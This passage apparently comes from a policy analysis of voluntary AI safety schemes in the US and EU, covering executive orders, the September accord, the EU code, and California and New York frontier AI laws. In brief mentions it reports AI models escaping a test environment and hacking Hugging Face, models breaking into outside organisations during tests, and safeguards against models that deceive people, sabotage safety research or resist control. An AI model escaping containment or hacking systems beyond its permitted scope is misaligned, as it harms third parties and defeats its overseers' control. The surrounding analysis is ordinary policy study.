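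The limited release of Anthropic's Mythos model then gave the companies reason to worry about how officials would treat a developer that cooperated. Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release, so it shared Mythos with the government and with selected companies whose software much of the internet depends on. According to press reports cited by Kahn, the White House then stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, but officials did not examine its wider release as closely. The Congressional Research Service reported that by July 2026 the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

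A company watching these events could have concluded that showing a model to officials invites restrictions, or that officials would step in with or without a formal scheme. In the joining inequality, the second belief raises the chance of restrictions both for a company that stays out (p0) and for one that joins (p1), so it is not a reason to refuse to join. Anthropic had been subject to the restrictions and still supported the draft order in May. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the existing system of back-channel access "opaque and essentially lawless".

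### Who objected to the May draft

Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether a model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give officials and trusted partners access up to 90 days before public release, so they could find and fix weaknesses the model might exploit. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

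The warning that voluntary review would become compulsory came from David Sacks, a technology investor who had left his White House post in March. He had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. According to Politico, as summarised by Kahn, he then gave Trump his warning about licensing and a future administration, and said the review would slow releases. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that he was passing on the concerns of some in the AI industry, but do not name the companies.

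xAI chief Elon Musk and Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Kahn describes their calls as similar to Sacks's. Semafor reports that Musk and others won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted faster AI development. Neither Axios nor Semafor reports what Musk or Zuckerberg told the president, and Meta and xAI did not immediately answer Axios's questions. These reports therefore do not justify attributing Sacks's argument about a future administration to either company.

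Trump's explanation was that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. That objection is about delay, and it would have applied even if the scheme had stayed voluntary for ever. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation".

Other objections were practical. An industry source asked why the Treasury would lead the work on software weaknesses, and whether a company that had given a model to the US government could still show it to allied governments for their own tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If officials had spent 90 days on each, they would have had about six under test at any time.

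Sacks had some reason to expect licensing. A week before the planned signing, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the FDA's approval of new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking the president to make testing compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones.

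These demands made a mandate more likely whether or not companies accepted the voluntary scheme. Sacks's argument depends on the claim that the scheme would make one even more likely. Officials who had already built a testing process could have made it compulsory more easily than officials starting from nothing. But the demand for testing came from what Mythos could do, which cancelling a signing ceremony did not change.

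Semafor reported that OpenAI, which had backed the draft along with Anthropic, was also promoting AI regulation in the states with the White House's approval. A company that asks for regulation is unlikely to refuse a voluntary scheme for fear that it may lead to regulation.

### What changed by 2 June

Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony twelve days after the cancellation (Fortune, 2026). Under the official text of Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models.

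The leaked May draft had contained the same clause, word for word. That draft failed anyway, so the objectors either did not trust the clause or cared more about something else. The most visible change was to the review period, which fell from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks obtained the shorter period, limited the order to advanced models, and kept it voluntary when some officials wanted it to be mandatory.

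In terms of the joining inequality, the shorter review lowered the cost of taking part (c) but barely changed the chance of a later mandate. If fear of a future administration had been the main objection, a shorter review would not have answered it, since that administration could make a 30-day review compulsory as easily as a 90-day one. This suggests that delay mattered more than fear of a mandate. Sacks may still have been sincere about hardening. He and Ryan Baasch, the council's deputy director, had pushed for the clause against licensing, and he may have decided that it was the most he could get.

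The reduction is also smaller than it looks, because the 30 days end when a company gives the model to trusted partners, and the public release may come later. If a company plans to release a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, 61 days before the public release.

The order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The order also reduced CAISI's parent agency, which had led on testing, to a consulting role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are covered. This may have changed the risk of joining for some companies, because an intelligence agency can learn things from a model that a standards body would not look for. The Congressional Research Service warned that participants might face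 more probing questions about how they had built and trained their models.

The order also told agencies to attach confidentiality, intellectual property and "use" requirements to the government's access. The "use" requirements could amount to a use limit, but the order left the details to a framework that the agencies had 60 days to write.

### Pressure on Meta and an unpublished framework

By late June OpenAI, Google and other developers were submitting their latest models for review, and the White House publicly urged Meta to do the same, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Officials could apply this pressure because there were so few AI developers that, when most took part, a missing one attracted attention. When EPA sought volunteers among nanomaterial makers, hardly anybody outside the industry would have noticed which ones stayed away.

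Meta may not yet have agreed because it feared a mandate. Zuckerberg had reportedly helped to stop the May order, but Meta could also have disliked the delay, the loss of secrecy or particular terms of the agreement. Without a statement from the company, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

In early August a White House official said the agencies had finished the framework on time and had begun talks on next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration did not publish the framework but showed it to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller developers and those that let anyone download their models (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to release it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of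 WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) argued that the government should develop the review process in the open.

A small developer deciding whether to take part could not read what the government promised about developers' data or learn the threshold at which a model would be covered. This uncertainty can deter a company more than a known burden would. The secrecy also makes the scheme less useful for testing whether fear of regulation keeps firms out. In aviation, researchers can compare participation before and after the FAA published its limits on enforcement, but nobody outside the selected group knows whether the AI framework contains a similar limit.

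### The September accord

Trump and six company leaders signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The name comes from an order Trump issued the same day, which renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk, whose xAI had become part of SpaceX.

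The companies promised to set up internal controls, to hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and to have a committee of each company's board review the findings of internal and external auditors. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that some companies were already doing some of this or had previously promised to. The accord set no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

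The six companies that signed also agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Four months earlier, in May, Sacks had reportedly warned that a voluntary scheme could become a legal duty.

*Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg was the accord's chief architect. He discussed the idea with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner, and sent round a draft before the signing. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and one "that the whole industry could come to". Meta declined to comment to Politico on his role.

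The four texts that the companies considered between 2023 and 2026 differ in what they asked for and in what they said about later law.

| Text | What a company would do | Wording on later law | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges, July 2023 | Test, secure and report on its models | Promises last until regulation covers the same issues | 16 companies signed by July 2024 |
| Draft order, May 2026 | Give officials a model up to 90 days before release | Authorises no licensing | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against it; OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |
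| Order 14409, June 2026 | Give officials a model up to 30 days before partners get it | Authorises no licensing | Trump signed it; several developers submitted models |
| Accord, September 2026 | Set up controls, hire an auditor, involve the board | Steps may later become law | Six companies signed |

Companies signed two texts that anticipated a mandate, while the strongest opposition was to a text that disclaimed any. Companies seem to have reacted more to what they had to give the government than to the wording about later law. The May draft would have given officials access to unreleased models for up to three months. Under the accord, a company hires its own auditor, reports to its own board and can release a model whenever it likes.

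Four texts are too few to prove much, and they came from two very different administrations. The companies also had different aims. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both pushed for government guardrails. The sentence about codifying the steps might therefore have attracted them. Meta and xAI are the more informative cases, because their leaders had lobbied against the May draft but still signed a text that mentioned legislation.

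The companies may also have thought a federal law unlikely while Trump was president. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

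### Microsoft and Amazon

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch at which the other leaders agreed the accord, but their companies did not sign it. Neither Kanchwala nor Rugaber and colleagues give a reason, and neither company has made a statement suggesting that it feared the sentence about codification.

Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to be averse to voluntary schemes in general, given their record. Both were in the first group to sign the 2023 pledges, and Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft 73 per cent and Amazon 67 per cent, well above the average. Microsoft was also among the companies invited to the May signing. The two may have objected to the text, to the way Zuckerberg and Huang gathered support for it, or only to the short notice. They could still join, and any reason they gave then would be better evidence than their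 silence.

### Deadlines and a new task force

Trump announced a task force to oversee the effort on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on the first dates, which are listed in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

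| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set out a plan and schedule for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt baseline company standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

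The steps remain voluntary. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House described them as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls will cover. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum.

The dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas Wang and colleagues had to decide what counted as "empowering" a safety team. A company that worries about a later law could still satisfy every item by choosing a lenient auditor and giving it a narrow job. The contents of the audits will therefore be better evidence of the companies' willingness than the number of auditors hired.

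CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), under a headline about concerns for the centre's independence. Pilots trust NASA with their reports partly because it has no power over them. A developer that agreed to testing by a technical centre might trust it less if the results could reach the president's advisers, who can decide to restrict its model, as they did with Mythos.

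### The bills in Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026, and none was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

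Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the main new constraints on a developer would be the evaluations and the government's power to stop a release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Sacks warned about this kind of licensing, and the clause in Order 14409 does not prevent Congress from enacting it.

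The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Some of this resembles a binding version of the voluntary schemes. Through its agreements, CAISI showed that government staff could test models before release, and all three bills would put the regulator in the department where CAISI works. Frazier and Rozenshtein had conceded that a voluntary programme could become a template in this way. But none of the voluntary schemes asked companies to accept liability or limits on the growth of AI abilities, so the SAFE AI Act cannot have taken those ideas from them.

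The volunteers also probably did not cause the bills. Anthropic had disclosed Mythos's hacking abilities before the May draft, and by early August the public knew that AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Congress would have had reasons to act even if every developer had refused testing, much as the attack on Colonial led to compulsory pipeline rules whether or not other operators had accepted reviews.

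Refusing to take part might even have made a mandate more likely. The Congressional Research Service noted that the voluntary order would leave gaps if major developers declined, and invited Congress to consider whether to require tests instead. With so few developers, one prominent refusal could have given supporters of a mandate a strong example.

### Other reasons for joining

Fear of regulation could also have drawn the companies in, but the evidence is mostly timing. The six signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, which made strong AI legislation much more likely, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), though it would still need Trump's signature. The deadlines followed a month after the vote. In Segerson and Miceli's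 model, a company offers more when a law is more likely, so the companies may have set dates to show the new Congress that self-regulation was working. The task force would probably have asked for dates anyway, since it had adopted its charter before the election.

Companies could also have hoped that a federal scheme would protect them from state laws, some of which already applied to frontier developers. This explanation fits OpenAI badly, because it was asking states to regulate. Signing also offered no clear protection, because an accord between the president and six companies cannot override a state's law.

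The government is also a customer. On 5 June Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Under Order 14409, officials also help choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein think this would let officials pick winners and losers. A developer that sells to the government therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. But Microsoft and Amazon are both large government suppliers and did not sign the accord, so wanting contracts was not enough by itself to make a firm sign.

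Reputation is a simpler explanation, and it fits the 2023 scores. Companies did best on what customers could see, such as descriptions of a model's abilities, and worst on security measures that only an inspector would notice. The accord offered them good publicity for steps that several were already taking. For those companies, the benefit of signing (b) was larger than the cost (c) even if nothing else followed, and a slightly higher chance of a law would not have changed their decision.

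## Europe, California and New York: joining when the law already exists

When the European Union asked AI developers to sign a voluntary code in July 2025, the law behind it had been in force for almost a year. Because the mandate was already certain, signing could change only how much of a burden the mandate would be for a company.

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer a *general-purpose AI model*, meaning one that can do many different tasks. They must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to a European Commission question-and-answer document, companies whose models pose this risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious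 incidents and protect the model from theft.

### What a signatory gains

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which has three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a standard documentation form, and the copyright chapter gives practical steps for the copyright policy. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models. It calls for a safety framework, testing by independent outsiders in most cases, and reports of serious incidents by fixed deadlines, the shortest of which is two days. The Act itself requires only that reports be made "without undue delay".

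A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission's AI Office will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, and would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. A company that stays out has to report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

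Signatories could also expect smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion that is €3 billion, so even a small reduction could be valuable.

Signing the code does not oblige a company to accept stricter terms later. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and a company might worry that each version will add requirements, but signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission has to invite them to sign each new text. A company that leaves loses the benefits of signing and probably attracts attention.

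### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's AI code. He said the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and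 security* (2025).

Both companies objected to terms that were already written, and Kaplan did not predict that the code would tighten. His claim that it went beyond the Act is partly right, since the Act does not mention independent testers or a two-day deadline, but a code meant to fill in a law's details will always contain things the law does not.

Meta could have made a ratchet argument, that signing the code would help turn it into a requirement. As passed in 2024, the Act allowed the Commission to give a code general validity across the EU, and a code that most of the industry had signed would have been an easy candidate. Even without that, regulators tend to treat what most companies do as the standard for the rest. But refusing gave Meta little protection from this, because the AI Office can ask a company that did not sign to compare itself with the code. Refusing may have left Meta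 freer to argue in court that the Act requires less than the code, which would be harder for a company that had agreed to follow the code.

xAI's choice fits fear of later safety rules even less well. The chapter it signed is the most intrusive of the three for a frontier developer, and the one that a future safety law would be most likely to copy. A company worried mainly about that law would have had more reason to sign the other two chapters and avoid this one.

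Other companies signed despite similar complaints. Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe and that some requirements might expose trade secrets. According to Bertuzzi, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If there was such pressure, the signatures are weak evidence that companies liked the terms, but Meta's refusal shows that a large company could resist it.

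### Since enforcement began

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to test models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that she left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, including some that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal inquiries. The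 Commission did not name any recipients, and Meta did not immediately tell Euractiv whether it had received questions.

Cooperative companies may therefore have received fewer formal letters, though Virkkunen did not say that signing the code made the difference. Signing did not protect companies from questions after a serious incident. In July 2026 OpenAI, a signatory, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and Anthropic, also a signatory, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and what they had changed, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

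There is no public record of a penalty against Meta for refusing. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations, removal of models from the market and fines. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which it said matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, points out that Meta would have to give the AI Office less documentation if it published the model's weights under a genuinely open licence. But that exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it may help Meta little with its strongest models.

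The code remains voluntary, but companies now find it hard to ignore. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. In effect, the code has become the reference point even for companies that rejected it. Signatories gave it some authority, but the Act had given it that role before anybody signed.

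### Safety frameworks, from Seoul to state law

The United States had no such law when its companies first promised to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

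Meta and xAI were among the first 16 companies to join, so both made a safety promise before they objected to the European code. About 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, and nobody could penalise the others for not doing so. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary company commitments the weakest in institutional design.

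California turned part of the promise into law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Large developers must now publish a framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

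New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have stopped companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on release, cut the fines and brought the text closer to California's. They also created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law.

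| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Above 10²⁶ calculations | Above 10²⁶ calculations |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce risks, secure models | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
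| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Dates | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

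Neither state copied the hardest part of the Seoul text, the promise to stop if a model is too dangerous. California, for example, only requires a company to say how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous. Both states made companies publish documents, which the companies had already been willing to do. A company that had already published a framework had relatively little to add, so complying probably took less work for companies that had kept their promise than for those that had ignored it.

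Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the final amendments lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

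Because of its narrow wording, SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face the following summer, and Wiener thought this was a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later his office announced the next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

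A voluntary promise became a disclosure law in 16 months, and a year later the governor asked for standards. Although this sequence looks like a ratchet, the governor's order came after a hack by models that the law did not cover. Companies' willingness to publish frameworks gave California a convenient place to start, but it does not explain why the state wanted to go further.

### Who supported the state laws

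Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote, while OpenAI lobbied against it. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. OpenAI had done both, but it did not get the change it asked for. The letter is unusually clear evidence that a company saw voluntary agreements as a possible substitute for a mandate, as in Segerson and Miceli's model.

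Other parts of the industry opposed the bill through trade associations. After the signing, Meta called the law a positive step, though it had recently announced a campaign group to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and also asked for a federal law. But investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had funded a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act.

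*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI went further in August 2026, asking California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. The request came a month after the Hugging Face disclosure. OpenAI had already adopted much of what it wanted the law to require, and said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might also be necessary.

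Anthropic's support, and OpenAI's after 2025, is evidence against the idea that frontier companies generally fear a mandate enough to avoid schemes that might lead to one. We can infer little from it about Meta or xAI, the two companies that declined to sign part or all of the European code.

### Whether enforceable promises become vaguer

SB 53 lets each company write the safety framework that California will hold it to. Suppose one company promises to install a particular monitoring system before releasing any model that completes a certain hacking test, while another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with strong hacking abilities. An official can check whether the first company broke its promise, but would struggle to prove that the second did.

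The law limits this incentive a little. Companies must cover certain topics, such as how they set thresholds and secure their models. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. They can also change a promise that proves too strict if they publish the reason, so they don't have to be vague from the start.

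The penalty is also small. The smallest company subject to the full duties, with $500 million in revenue, would lose 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a single violation. For the largest developers, the fine would be trivial compared with the cost of delaying a model by a week, although a state's accusation could hurt them in other lawsuits or with customers.

A comment on a forum article, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, predicted that companies might find it safer to say nothing about catastrophic risk if they can be penalised for misleading claims about it. The good-faith exemption weakens this argument, and the law requires large developers to make some disclosures.

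Anthropic made the most conspicuous change to a framework in February 2026, when it removed its unilateral commitment to pause the training or release of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, it would consider delaying development if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, replaces some firm commitments with public goals, and adds regular reports on risk.

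SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier, but the timing alone does not show that the law caused the change. Anthropic instead said that tests for dangerous abilities often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone, and that politics had turned against regulation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also said that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. On this account, Anthropic weakened its promise partly because it expected too little regulation of its competitors.

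Anthropic had also protected itself from the legal risk in December 2025 by publishing a separate document to meet SB 53's requirements. It said its older policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law. A company with two documents has less reason to weaken the voluntary one, but good reason to put its boldest promises there, where SB 53 is less likely to apply to them. This is probably the best evidence that enforcement affects how companies arrange their promises, even if no company has become less careful.

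OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025, before Wiener added the duty to publish frameworks to California's SB 53 in July. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind expanded its framework that September, a week before Newsom signed the law. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people and extended its treatment of models that might resist human control.

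These revisions did not all go in the same direction. For each of the two that loosened a promise, the company gave a reason related to competitors, but companies might prefer to give that reason even if lawyers had asked for the change. A better test would compare the frameworks of companies above the $500 million threshold with those of developers just below it, which need not publish one, before and after January 2026. If only the larger companies' frameworks became less specific, the law would be the more likely cause.

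### The first alleged breach

OpenAI's framework faced its first legal test within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it classified as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* report explains that the company had no definitive proof that the model reached this level but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have used them. OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its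 tests suggested the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI wrote the disputed passage before SB 53 became law, so the ambiguity was not meant as a defence against that law. Other companies can still learn from the dispute how useful an unclear sentence can be. The dispute also makes caution riskier, because OpenAI exposed itself to the allegation by classifying the model as High without being certain. A company that wanted to avoid such allegations could wait for firmer proof before declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, and outsiders would find that much harder to notice than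 a change of wording.

California has since taken a different route through its attorney general, Rob Bonta. In late September he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face hack and other incidents (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On 15 November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

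A state can accuse a company of misleading the public about safety even if the state has no law on safety frameworks. A company that kept its framework vague to avoid SB 53 could still be accused over its advertisements, interviews and blog posts. It could lower that risk by promising less everywhere or by keeping its promises.

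## The cases compared, and studies of many firms at once

The table covers nineteen schemes. It leaves out Responsible Care, which the chemical industry ran itself, and the British nanomaterial scheme, which fared much like the American one. "None on record" means that no company publicly gave fear of later rules as a reason for staying out, though some may have had that reason without saying so.

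| Scheme | What it asked | Who joined | Did it harden, and why? | Did firms name later rules as a reason to stay out? | Strongest other explanation for the turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to NASA, 1976 | Report mistakes and hazards | 106,087 reports in 2023 | No | None on record | Protection from fines |
| California exhaust controls, 1960 | Submit a working device | Four outside firms, no carmaker | Yes, automatically, when outsiders' devices passed | Not publicly; prosecutors alleged agreed delay | No buyers for cleaner exhaust |
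| 33/50, 1991 | Cut releases of 17 chemicals | About one in six invited companies | No, but Congress had already ordered air rules | None on record | Small polluters had little to gain |
| Greenhouse gas register, 1992 | Report emissions or cuts | About 200 organisations | Yes, 2009; cause unclear | Partly: early cuts might not count | Little reward for full reports |
| Flight data, 1995 | Analyse recordings, share summaries | 4 US airlines in 1997, 33 of 94 in 2011 | No | None in 76 answers | Unprotected data, later cost |
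| Children's medicines, 1997 | Test drugs in children | Rewards for 254 drugs by 2023 | Yes, 2003; the reward left gaps | None on record | Size of the reward |
| High-volume chemicals, 1998 | Fill gaps in hazard data | Sponsors for 69% of chemicals | Partly; some chemicals had no sponsor | None on record | Trade association support |
| Trial registration, 2000 | List trials the law did not cover | 575 companies on the register by late 2005 | Yes, 2007; companies had hidden results | None on record | Journals' deadline |
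| Genomic data, 2005 | Share exploratory findings | Over 50 submissions in 20 years | Proposed in 2023 | No; they feared for their own drugs | Patents and secrecy |
| Nanomaterials, 2008 | Send existing data or sponsor tests | 31 companies, about 10% of materials | Yes, 2017; few had reported | None on record | Secrecy |
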